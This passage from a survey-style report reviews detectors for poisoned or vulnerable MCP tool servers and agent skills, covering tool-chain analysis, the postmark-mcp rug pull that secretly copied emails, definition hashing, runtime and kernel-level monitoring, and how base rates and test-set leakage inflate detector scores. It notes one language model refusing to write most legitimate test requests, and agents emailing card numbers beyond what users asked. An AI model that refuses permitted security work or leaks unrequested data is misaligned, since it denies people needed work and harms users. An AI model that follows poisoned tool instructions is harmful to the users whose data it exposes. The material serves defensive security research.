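| 4 | The links connect the two tools without visiting any tool twice |
| 5 | At least one link carries data |
| 6 | The chain has at most three links, and so at most four tools |

The gates are deterministic, but they rely on labels from the model. The model judges pairs of tools from their names and summaries and receives the code only later, when it analyses whole chains. A wrong label can therefore pass every gate. The researchers checked all the links that SCAN-MCP had kept in a sample of 100 servers and found about 98% of them correct.

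About 3% of the reported chains have only enablement links, although the fifth gate should have removed them.

The prompts require code citations, but no program fully enforces this requirement. The researchers compared 2,792 citations with the code. Of these, 2,418 matched word for word and another 200 matched after minor clean-up. The researchers examined 38 of the remaining citations by hand and found that 35 referred to relevant code and 3 to the code of an unrelated tool.

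### Candidates, reports and confirmed findings

The researchers use three terms for how much evidence supports a problem:

- A candidate is a data flow within one tool, or a chain of tools, that has passed the automatic checks.
- A report is a candidate with an outlined demonstration that nobody has run yet.
- A confirmed finding is a report whose expected effect an analyst has reproduced in the sandbox.

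SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Of the reports, 18,701 concerned a single tool and 8,422 (31.05%) concerned a chain of tools. SCAN-MCP left out 10.7% of the tools because it could not match them to their code.

The analysts confirmed 124 (82.67%) of the 150 reports from the 100 sampled servers, including 19 of the 20 chains. Some of the other 26 may also be real, because they include reports that the analysts could not test without an account or storage service.

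They then checked whether the 19 confirmed chains needed several tools. Starting from the same clean state, they tried to produce each effect with the last tool alone and failed in all 19 cases. This is good evidence that the danger came from the combination, at least for the inputs they tried.

One report concerned a widely used server for controlling a web browser. Three of the server's tools, which open a page, click on it and upload a file, could be used in sequence to send a private file to an attacker's website. The vendor first replied that the problem was outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later it fixed the problem by changing how the server handles file uploads.

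It would be wrong to estimate the number of vulnerabilities by multiplying 27,123 by 82.67%, because the sample is not typical of the whole collection. The sampled servers averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 across the collection. The sample also had no chain reports from servers with 50 or more tools, which account for 30.9% of chain reports overall. SCAN-MCP may be less precise on such servers, where the model has to judge thousands of pairs.

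The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. The published 95% interval for precision, 76.67% to 88.67%, was calculated as if the reports were independent. Reports from one server often involve the same code and setup, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

### Comparison with other analysers

The researchers ran four other analysers on the same 100 servers and tried to confirm the analysers' reports by the same rules. Each cell below gives the number of confirmed reports out of the total.

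| Analyser | Single tools | Chains | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 of 141 | 0 of 0 | 19.15% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 of 191 | 0 of 0 | 36.65% |
| Cisco's scanner | 0 of 2 | 0 of 0 | 0% |
| Language model alone | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 50.79% |
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 82.67% |

The language model that SCAN-MCP uses for reasoning found six real chains when it read the raw repositories on its own, without a graph. SCAN-MCP found all six and 13 more.

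Cisco's scanner ran in the mode that compares a tool's code with its description. Most of the flaws in this test are in tools whose code matches their descriptions, so the scanner's two false reports are weak evidence of how well it detects deception. The other analysers were also at a disadvantage, because SCAN-MCP's reports are designed around an effect that an analyst can reproduce. Reporting a real weakness without an obvious demonstration would count against any analyser.

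The same strict standard helps explain why Semgrep did much worse here than in the MCPInspect study, which did not require anyone to reproduce an effect.

SCAN-MCP had the best precision, but it missed many flaws that other analysers found. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, and the language model on its own found 44. Adding those 44 to SCAN-MCP's 105 gives at least 149 such flaws in the sampled servers, so SCAN-MCP found at most about 70% of them. A team that can handle the extra checking would do better to run more than one analyser.

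### What the filters remove

The researchers also removed parts of SCAN-MCP one at a time, a test known as an ablation:

| Version | Single tools | Chains | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 82.67% |
| Without slicing | 46 of 215 | 0 of 0 | 21.40% |
| Without filters | 141 of 423 | 27 of 96 | 32.37% |
| Without links between tools | 105 of 130 | 0 of 0 | 80.77% |

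Removing the filters, which check the model's proposals for supporting code and known patterns, raised the number of reports from 150 to 519. Precision fell to 32.37%, but the analysts confirmed 168 findings instead of 124. The 168 included all of the original 124, plus 36 single-tool flaws and 8 chains.

The filters had therefore removed 325 unconfirmed reports along with 44 real problems. Without the filters, an analyst would have to check about eight more reports for each additional real problem found. That may be too much work for a marketplace with thousands of servers, but a company could reasonably accept it for one server that will handle customer records.

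Slicing mattered more than the filters. Without it, SCAN-MCP found no chains and had lower precision than the language model working alone. The paper doesn't explain this result. Perhaps the later stages depend on a short, accurate summary of each tool, and the model could not produce one from unsliced code.

### Chains outside SCAN-MCP's reach

SCAN-MCP assumes that servers are honest and run the code they publish. That assumption holds for the file writer and the command runner, whose developer overlooked a dangerous combination, but not for a server that deliberately interferes with other tools, as in shadowing. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studied that case and found that a malicious tool could insert itself into the agent's work alongside at least 75% of the 66 real tools tested.

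SCAN-MCP also looks for chains only within a single server, so it never compares a mailbox tool on one server with a web-posting tool on another. The researchers leave chains that span servers to future work because tools on different servers can share data in ways that are hard to trace or reproduce. Nine of the ten chains in the test from *Parasites in the Toolchain* spanned servers.

Computing cost is a smaller obstacle. For a server with 22 tools, judging one pair cost about $0.0004 and took 0.44 seconds. A user with 100 tools from several servers would have 9,900 pairs to check, which at those rates would cost about $4 and take a little over an hour. The host application could run this check because it knows which servers the user has connected.

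SCAN-MCP's overall recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the exploitable flaws in these servers. The full version found 124 (73.8%) of the 168 problems that the version without filters confirmed, but both versions miss a chain if the model fails to identify a source, a sink or a link.

### Running the chain

Some detectors run suspicious chains automatically. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) starts from tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous operation and works backwards to the tools that could supply those inputs. It extracted 2,388 candidate chains from 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. In a sample checked by hand, 96.49% of the links and 91.50% of the complete chains were correct; the figure is lower for chains because one wrong link makes the whole chain incorrect.

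ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities by running the applications, and 302 of them (82.7%) needed more than one tool. Chains made up only 15% of SCAN-MCP's confirmed findings. These shares are not directly comparable, because ChainFuzzer was built to find chains and tested whole applications, where tools from different sources can interact.

A chain can also leak data without an attacker. In AgentRaft's main example, a user asks an agent to send the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The file tool returns the whole transaction record, and the agent emails the card number and security code as well. Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as:

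(D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is all the data the agent retrieved, D_trans is the data it sent, D_int is the data the user wanted to share, and D_nec is any other data the task required. AgentRaft writes requests that should trigger a particular chain of tools, records what the agent sends, and has several language models vote on which data was unnecessary.

In tests of five real agents, including Claude Code and Codex, 759 of 2,337 completed chains (32.48%) sent more data than they should have. In those chains, almost 80% of the transmitted fields were neither requested nor needed. The auditor's email requires both the file tool and the mail tool, so a permissions check would not flag either as excessive. A detector has to compare the outgoing message with the user's request to catch the leak, and the message doesn't exist until the agent runs.

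## Catching changed definitions and harmful behaviour after approval

Approval by a user or a scanner applies only to the server as it was at the time. The developer can later change a tool's definition or code. If the new version is harmful, the change is called a rug pull. To catch one, a detector has to compare the server with the approved version or observe its behaviour while it runs.

### Comparing a definition with the approved version

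A client or scanner can detect a changed definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. The check works as follows:

1. When the user approves `get_weather`, the client puts the tool's name, description, input schema and other fields into a fixed order and calculates their hash.
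2. It stores the hash with the names of the tool and the server.
3. Whenever it fetches the tool list again, it recalculates the hash.
4. If the two hashes match, it passes the definition to the model. If they differ, it holds the tool back and asks the user again.

If the weather server's developer adds a rule about email to the description, the hash changes, so the client can block the new description before the model reads it, however innocent the wording. But correcting a spelling mistake would also change the hash. If the client also keeps the old text, it can show the user what changed or send the new text to a scanner.

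Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* describes a flaw that Check Point researchers found in the Cursor editor. An attacker could get a user to approve a harmless file and then add a malicious command to it, and Cursor would not ask for approval again.

Hashing a tool's definition cannot reveal that the tool was already poisoned when the user approved it. It also misses code changes that leave the definition the same, which may be the bigger gap. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* describes 82 malicious modifications of real MCP servers, 52 of which (63%) left the tool list byte-for-byte identical. The researchers wrote the modifications and chose the mix, so the share among real attacks could differ.

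Kraishan recommends that clients also store a hash of the server's package and the host name of a remote server. Each of these fingerprints covers different changes:

| Change after approval | Definition hash | Package hash | Host name |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text in a tool's description | Detects it | Detects it if it comes in a new package | Misses it |
| New code in a local server's package, same definitions | Misses it | Detects it | Does not apply |
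| New code on a remote server, same definitions and address | Misses it | Does not apply | Misses it |
| Remote server moved to another host | Misses it | Does not apply | Detects it |

None of the three helps when the operator of a remote server changes only its code.

### How often servers change

The official registry keeps no history of tool definitions, so nobody can use it to calculate how many alarms definition hashing would raise. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected in August 2026 contains a tool definition. Kraishan's census compared other fields in the records, mainly each server's general description, packages and remote addresses.

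Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version:

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in what the server advertises | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Silent change | 3,612 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A change is silent if the server's wording or destination changes while its identifiers stay the same. Every rewritten description counts as a silent change, and about nine in ten silently changed servers had one. Many of these rewrites are probably ordinary edits, so the 40.6% figure does not measure suspicious behaviour.

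Of the events visible in the registry data, a move to another host is the closest to a rug pull. Kraishan expects most of the 370 moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Only about 36% of the version records list a remote address, so the share of remote servers that moved is probably well above 4.2%.

Among the servers that changed, at least half did so on the day they first appeared, and three quarters did so within a week. Developers may just be correcting new listings. A client that asked for approval after every such edit would quickly cause approval fatigue.

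Servers with silent changes also had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding from the census's scanner. Kraishan suggests that the silent changes and the findings both reflect a less careful development process. However, this comparison did not adjust for the size or age of the code, and larger and older projects generally had more findings. A silent change is therefore a reason to inspect a server more closely, but only weak evidence of a problem.

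### The postmark-mcp package

A real rug pull came to light in September 2025. Postmark, an email-sending service, hosts its official MCP server on GitHub. According to Koi Security, which discovered the attack, someone copied that code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. In version 1.0.16, the attacker added one line that sent a blind copy (BCC) of every email to an outside address. Postmark said in its *Security Alert* that it had not published its server on npm and had nothing to do with the package.

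The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. This is not a count of victims, because one user can download a package several times and automated systems also download packages.

Postmark and Koi Security both describe an attacker who built trust over 15 harmless versions, which appears to have taken only about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The public warning in OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, followed on 26 September.

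A hash of the tool definitions would probably have missed the attack, because the added line changed the code, not the tools' descriptions. A hash of the package would have changed with version 1.0.16, but also with every harmless version before it. Users who stayed on an earlier version were safe from the added line.

Comparing the code with the description had a better chance of working, because a hidden copy to a stranger is an undeclared side effect, which DCIChecker looks for. A reviewer who compared the package with Postmark's official code would also have had very little to read.

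### Listing a server's tools twice

*Exposed by Design* used a test program called Corvus to check live servers for changed tool definitions in July 2026. Corvus fetches the tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls one of the tools, and fetches the list again. It raises an alarm if a tool's name or the hash of its schema has changed without an announcement from the server. If that hash covers only the input schema, Corvus would miss a new sentence in a tool's description.

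The test can catch a server that changes its tools during a session but not one that changes them a week later. Retesting a server after a few days is often impossible because many are short-lived. Of the 464 servers the researcher confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were no longer reachable three days later.

Corvus reported signs of tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 servers it tested. This count combines results from repeatedly listing a server's tools with results from three other tests, including a search for known injection phrases, so it does not show how many servers changed their tools. The researcher reviewed the most serious findings by hand and filed 68 security advisories, but had not yet measured the precision or recall of Corvus's individual tests.

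In the scan of 21 July, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (22.8%) exposed tools without requiring any credential. This is a better measure of open access than the 380 servers (91.8%) that lacked OAuth, because many of those still require a fixed token or an API key.

The researcher counted 687 unauthenticated tools for running shell commands across 640 confirmed servers. This count also needs careful interpretation, because the tools were identified largely by names and descriptions such as `run_command`. One server can offer several such tools, and some may be more restricted than their names suggest. If a tool does run any command, an attacker can call it directly without tricking an agent, and a check in the user's own application would not detect the call.

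### Confirming a flaw by running the server

Corvus tests a server from outside, without its code. *VIPER-MCP* describes a tool that uses the code to decide what to test:

1. A static analyser traces tool arguments to three kinds of sensitive operation: running a command, sending a web request and accessing a file.
2. A second pass works out which tool each path belongs to.
3. VIPER-MCP starts the server in an isolated environment, with monitoring code attached to the sensitive functions.
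4. A test agent receives requests in ordinary language that should lead it to call the suspicious tool. The monitoring code records whether the test input reaches the sensitive function.
5. Language models use this record to revise the request and try again.

The tool reports a flaw only if the test input reaches the sensitive function at runtime. The researchers compared it with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 harmless ones:

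| Scanner | Vulnerable servers found, of 130 | Harmless servers flagged, of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 0 |
| McpSafetyScanner | 47 | 56 |
| Cisco's scanner, with a language model | 35 | 32 |

McpSafetyScanner, a team of agents that Radosevich and Halloran built, flagged more harmless servers than vulnerable ones. The researchers had changed its prompt to get a yes-or-no verdict, which may have hurt its results. Cisco's scanner worked from tool descriptions and settings, which don't reveal most of these flaws.

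The test favoured VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers itself. The other 63 had publicly known vulnerabilities. If VIPER-MCP found all 67 of its own again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%, compared with 7.7% across all 130. The researchers attribute the misses to kinds of flaw that VIPER-MCP does not yet cover, such as database injection.

Zero false alarms on 130 harmless servers is a strong result, but the true false positive rate could be above zero. A scanner with a true rate of 2% would flag none of the 130 about 7% of the time.

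Both the code analysis and the feedback from the running server helped VIPER-MCP find vulnerable servers. Without the second pass, it missed 45 such servers, and when it randomly chose which requests to revise, instead of using their results, it missed 53. The choice of language model mattered more. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the test requests, the system confirmed flaws in at most two of the 130 servers, because the model refused to write most of the requests.

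In a scan of 39,884 repositories, VIPER-MCP confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. A full check took about 15 minutes per server on average, including less than a minute and a half for static analysis. That is acceptable before installation but slow for a server that changes every day.

VIPER-MCP finds coding mistakes that an outsider could exploit. It does not look for harm the developer intended, so it would not flag a poisoned definition attached to sound code. It would probably also have missed `postmark-mcp`, because the hidden email recipient came from the developer's code rather than from a tool argument.

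### What the kernel records

A tool can return a normal answer while secretly copying a password file, but to open that file it must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. It must do the same to start other programs or contact other machines. The sandbox in mcp-sec-audit also monitors this activity. In September 2026, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* tested whether detectors could learn to recognise attacks from records of this activity.

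The researchers ran 4,047 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, each in a fresh container, which keeps its files and processes separate from the rest of the machine. They kept three records of each session:

- a log of 15 types of system call, with about 3,500 events per session
- the tool definitions, fetched once at the start
- a transcript of the agent's messages, tool calls and results

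About half of the sessions used real MCP servers, some of them maliciously modified. In the others, any attack came through a file, a web page, the agent's saved memory or the user's own request. All credentials were fake. The researchers labelled a session malicious only if they had planted an attack and it visibly took effect, which happened in 1,358 sessions. They left out 396 sessions in which the agent used the tampered material but the expected effect did not appear.

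They then turned each session into 86 numbers. Of these, 57 came from the kernel log, such as how many programs started and how many outside addresses the session contacted. The other 29 came from the tool definitions and transcript, such as the length of the descriptions. None of the numbers identified a particular file or address.

Four of the detectors learned from these sessions in different ways:

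- XGBoost built 200 decision trees from the numbers, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.
- TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables of data, compared each new session with labelled ones.
- Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, received further training to give a verdict from a short summary of the kernel log.
- Qwen3-80B, a larger language model, received no further training but saw 14 labelled sessions as examples.

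For XGBoost, TabPFN and Llama, the researchers split the sessions into five parts and used each part to test a detector trained on the other four.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

The main comparison covers 1,871 sessions with MCP servers, of which 731 were malicious. The last three columns give each detector's recall when it could flag at most 1%, 5% or 10% of the non-malicious sessions.

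| Detector | Evidence | Recall and false positive rate at its normal setting | Recall at 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | All records | 92.2% at 3.8% | 86.2% | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| TabPFN | All records | 91.7% at 4.0% | 85.6% | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kernel log | 98.1% at 2.6% | 82.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-80B | All records | 73.2% at 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
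| Cisco's YARA rules | Tool definitions | 15.9% at 16.3% | | | |

Cisco's rules give only a yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust.

Cisco's rules did poorly partly because they checked only tool definitions, which most of the malicious modifications left unchanged. The 16.3% false-alarm rate may also include correct warnings about poisoned definitions, because the researchers counted a session as harmless if the server was poisoned but the agent never used the tampered tool. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the rules flag clean servers.

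The other comparison tool was Falco, a widely used engine that applies fixed rules to system calls. At its normal setting, every session in the collection matched at least one of its default rules, so its recall and false positive rate were both 100%. Falco's rules are designed for servers, where an unexpected shell or a hidden temporary file is suspicious, but Claude Code starts shells and writes such files during ordinary work. The result is therefore evidence against using those default rules on agents rather than against using kernel records.

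### How much of this carries over to new attacks

The high recall figures were measured under favourable conditions. The detectors were trained on the same types of attack, and the 731 malicious sessions came from at most 82 modifications, so most of these probably appeared in the training data too. The thresholds were also chosen using the test sessions. In real use, a team would have to set its threshold in advance and might get more false alarms than it planned for.

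To test the detectors on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers left a whole family of attacks out of the training data and then tested on that family. They reported AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious session higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Detector | Evidence | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar family |
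|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Definitions and transcript | 0.922 | 0.703 |
| XGBoost | Kernel log | 0.931 | 0.750 |
| XGBoost | All records | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kernel log | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-80B | All records | 0.835 | 0.810 |

Llama held up best, but it may have learned some features specific to the laboratory setup. Its session summaries included the network addresses contacted, and the simulated attackers used address ranges reserved for documentation. When the researchers trained and tested it with addresses and temporary file names hidden, its score on unfamiliar attacks fell from 0.922 to 0.759. Laboratory artefacts don't explain the whole drop, because real addresses and file names can be useful evidence.

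Detectors can also perform worse when the agent changes. The researchers recorded another 592 sessions with a different model and a simpler agent program. XGBoost scored 0.842 on these, but TabPFN scored only 0.662. The researchers traced TabPFN's low score to the number of temporary files. Claude Code always creates some, while the simpler program created none in 57% of sessions. A company that switches agents should therefore retest its detector.

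### Where kernel records help

The value of the kernel log depends on the attack. These scores are averages over ten detectors, tested on familiar types of attack:

| Attack | Definitions and transcript | Kernel log | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly writing data to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Instructions in tool metadata | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Instructions in retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
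| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

Secret logging is nearly invisible in the transcript but obvious in the kernel log. Instructions in a retrieved document are easier to detect in the transcript, because the harm is mainly in the text. Tool poisoning is closest to the case in the second row, where using the transcript and kernel log together worked clearly better than using either alone.

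The kernel log would probably not have helped much with `postmark-mcp`. The server already sent every email through Postmark, and the blind copy only added a recipient to the same request. The log would have recorded nearly the same connections, and encryption would normally have hidden the added recipient.

Kernel records are also unavailable for many MCP servers. The user of a remote server cannot log system calls on someone else's machine. The study's method requires a separate container for each session, and the researchers leave agents inside desktop applications and code editors to future work. The method therefore does not cover the usual setup in Cursor and Claude Desktop.

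### Cost and delay

The experiments required little money or computing time. Running the agent for all 4,047 sessions cost about $164 in model fees, and training and testing the detectors that use no language model took less than five hours of processor time. Fine-tuning one version of Llama took a little over three hours on a graphics processor.

The logs create a security risk. They include the beginning of the data that programs read and write, so in real use they could contain real passwords and private messages. The container also needs permission to trace its own processes, a permission the agent's task does not require.

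Investigating false alarms could cost more than the computing. A company with 1,000 harmless sessions a day would get about 10 false alarms a day at a false positive rate of 1% and about 50 at 5%. In the study, going from 1% to 5% raised XGBoost's recall from 86.2% to 93.6%. Whether the higher recall is worth about 40 more false alarms a day depends on what the agents can access.

The detectors also report only after a session has ended. Half of the study's sessions lasted less than nine seconds, so the delay can be short, but a real coding session may run for hours. A late alarm still lets a company replace a stolen key and remove the server before the next session, but it can't undo a private message the agent has already sent. A definition hash can block a changed tool before the model reads its description.

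## How far the reliability figures can be trusted

Most precision figures for detectors come from test sets where attacks are common. Poisoned tools are probably much rarer in ordinary use, which lowers precision even if the detector works as well as it did in the test.

### When poisoned tools are rare

With GPT-4o-mini as its last stage, MCP-Guard had a recall of 99.54% and a precision of 91.49% on a test set in which 41% of the items were attacks. It flagged 40 of the 621 harmless items, a false positive rate of 6.4%. Suppose a marketplace uses it to check 10,000 tools, of which 1% are poisoned:

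1. There are 100 poisoned tools and 9,900 harmless ones.
2. The detector finds 99.54% of the poisoned tools, which is nearly all of them.
3. It also flags 6.44% of the harmless tools, or about 638.
4. Its precision is 99.5 ÷ (99.5 + 637.7), or 13.5%.

About six in seven alarms from the same detector are now false. Reviewers would need about 106 hours to check the false alarms at ten minutes each.

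If r is the recall, f the false positive rate and p the share of tools that are poisoned, then:

precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this formula to four of the detectors that Xing and colleagues tested:

| Detector | F1 in the test | Precision in the test | If 10% are poisoned | If 1% | If 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 95.4% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 13.5% | 1.5% |
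| Classifier alone | 95.1% | 96.7% | 82.2% | 29.5% | 4.0% |
| MCP-Scan | 92.2% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 84.3% | 34.7% |
| Rules alone | 55.6% | 97.7% | 87.0% | 37.9% | 5.7% |

The full pipeline has the highest F1 in the test but the lowest precision at every poisoning rate. If poisoned tools are rare, MCP-Scan would suit a marketplace much better, although it misses 14% of them. Its precision estimate is based on a single false alarm among 621 harmless items, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.9%. In that case, if 1% of tools were poisoned, its precision would be about 49% rather than 84%.

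The real share of poisoned tools is unknown. Kraishan's census found none, but its rules may have missed many. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough figure for agent skills. Of the 98,380 skill records in the public dataset it describes, 157 (0.16%) are confirmed as malicious. That is a minimum, since some malicious skills probably escaped confirmation. If poisoned tools were equally rare, MCP-Guard's precision would be about 2.4%.

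This problem is well known in computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces it to a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that a useful network intrusion detector needs a very low false positive rate as well as high recall. More than twenty years later, most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, and very few reached one in a thousand. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare attacks, but warns that both can mislead if the test set contains too many attacks.

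### When the test items come from somewhere new

The calculation for 10,000 tools assumes that the false positive rate stays at 6.4%. That rate could be much higher on harmless tools that differ from those in the test.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect on skills. They combined public datasets into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills, and trained simple classifiers on the skills' instructions. The best one gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The researchers first tested it on a random fifth of the skills, then on skills from three sources that they had left out of the training data.

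| Test | Harmless skills flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 9.4% | 0.932 |
| Three unfamiliar sources | 62.4% | 0.665 |

(Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising malicious skills and one for recognising harmless ones.)

On the unfamiliar sources, the classifier still found 802 of 839 malicious skills, a recall of 95.6%, but it also flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones. Recall alone therefore overstates how reliable the classifier is.

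The training data probably explains the high false positive rate. After the three sources were removed, about 97% of the remaining harmless skills came from a single dataset, SkillTrustBench, so the classifier could have learned what that dataset looks like instead of what harmless skills have in common. Training on equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills lowered the rate to 43.3%, which is still far too high for practical use.

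The 62.4% rate is uncertain because 455 of the 545 harmless test skills came from one source. Different sources could have given a very different rate.

The researchers ran three existing scanners on the same unfamiliar skills:

| Detector | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
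| SkillSpector | 0.0% | 0.6% |

SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so its alarms were worse than random guesses. The comparison puts the scanners at a disadvantage because they received only each skill's main instruction file. SkillSpector also ran without its language model, and Cisco's alarms counted only if their severity was high or critical. The results therefore reflect performance under these settings, not the best each product can do.

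Using a second dataset does not guarantee an independent test. About 73% of the malicious records in the public dataset Agent Skill Malware also appear in another, MalSkillBench. If a detector were trained on MalSkillBench and tested on Agent Skill Malware, most of the malicious skills in the test would already have been in its training data. The researchers also found 34 skills that one source labelled malicious and another labelled harmless, and left them out of the benchmark.

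The same problem affects detectors of malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets. Their AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, than when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector could learn features of the datasets as well as the signs of an attack.

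The available data can make it impossible to test a tool-poisoning detector on a source held out of its training. Mattsson and colleagues took all their poisoned descriptions from MCPTox, so holding out MCPTox would leave no poisoned examples for training.

Artificial test cases can also contain clues that real ones lack. In one of CatchBench's sources, the order of the tools revealed the labels. Zhao and colleagues found a similar flaw when they planted faults in recordings of agents at work. A simple check for traces of the editing found every fault, so the team did not count results on those recordings as evidence.

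*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, reports that changes in the structure of a text mainly cause false alarms on harmless items. One change it tests is wrapping a prompt in JSON, the format of MCP tool definitions. A detector trained on plain prompts may therefore raise more false alarms on tool definitions than its published score suggests.

Researchers often take their harmless examples from well-known developers, whose tools may be tidier than most. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that tool annotations were 17.3 percentage points more common in a hand-picked sample of servers than in a random one. In the random sample, 122 of the 194 servers with tools had no annotations. If a detector treats missing annotations as suspicious, a test on hand-picked servers will understate its false positive rate.

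Recall can vary just as widely between test sets. The scanner from Invariant Labs found 85.65% of the attacks in the MCP-Guard test. In the *When MCP Servers Attack* test, it detected 4 of 120 malicious servers, all four of which had poisoned tool descriptions. A low score is not surprising there, because some of the other servers hid their attacks in code or launch commands. But a buyer who saw only one of these results would get a very different impression of the scanner depending on which one it was.

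### When scanners disagree

If several scanners mostly agreed on the same items, that would be some evidence that their verdicts are reliable. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, checked for such agreement on the ClawHub skill registry, which runs three scanners: one based on a language model, one that uses static analysis, and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs.

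All three scanners gave a clear verdict on 61,990 listings, and they disagreed on 23,702 of them (38.2%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446. The scanner based on a language model was the only one to flag 15,874 of the listings.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the same registry. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Each pair of scanners agreed barely more often than they would by chance, with a kappa between 0.045 and 0.082.

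Disagreement alone doesn't reveal which scanner is right, so Xiong and Zhang built a set of reference labels:

1. They kept only listings whose files exactly matched an archived copy, so that the reviewers and the scanners were judging the same version. This left a pool of 276 skills.
2. They divided the pool into groups. They sorted flagged skills by which scanners had flagged them, and the rest by how much the text suggested powerful capabilities.
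3. They drew 180 skills at random from these groups, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, with at least one from every group.
4. Two people with experience in software security labelled all 180 independently, without seeing the scanners' verdicts.
5. The two discussed their disagreements and settled on 69 skills that deserved a flag and 111 that did not.

The researchers then weighted each skill by the size of its group, so that the results describe the whole pool:

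| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Static analysis | 74.8% | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 15.5% |

A clean result from all three scanners was only weak evidence that a skill was safe, because the reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

These labels have a broader meaning than "malicious". The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, for example about privacy or money. VirusTotal mainly looks for malware, so some of the skills it missed may be ones it wasn't designed to catch. The two scanners were partly checking for different things, which also helps explain why their results disagree. The language model's scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal rated 4,643 suspicious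 and 210 malicious.

The pool is also small and unusual. It contains fewer than 1 in 200 of the listings that all three scanners covered, and it includes only skills that had not changed since the archive was made in March 2026. The published figures imply that about 39% of the pool deserved a flag. If that share is lower in the rest of the registry, the scanners' precision will be lower there too.

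These rates are for skills and don't carry over directly to MCP tools. A skill can contain pages of instructions for the agent, often with scripts that run on the user's machine, while a tool definition is usually much shorter and the code behind it runs in a server. But MCP scanners, like skill scanners, differ in the evidence they examine and the thresholds they set, so a similar comparison on MCP tools would probably find considerable disagreement.

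### When the grader knows which runs were attacks

Experiments that attack an agent can also go wrong when researchers judge whether each attack succeeded. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) describe how they got this wrong in an earlier experiment.

In one experiment, four small language models received simple tasks and up to five mock tools, including one that read an internal note and one that sent messages. The tool descriptions were either clean or poisoned with an instruction to forward data. A grading program classified each run and recorded successful attacks only in runs with poisoned descriptions, which looked like clear evidence that the poisoning worked.

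The grader could not have produced any other result. It could return "attack success" only if a flag marked the text as poisoned. Then a run could count as a successful attack just because the agent had used two tools. If a user's request required two tools and the agent made exactly the right calls, the grader recorded a completed task when the text was clean and a successful attack when it was poisoned.

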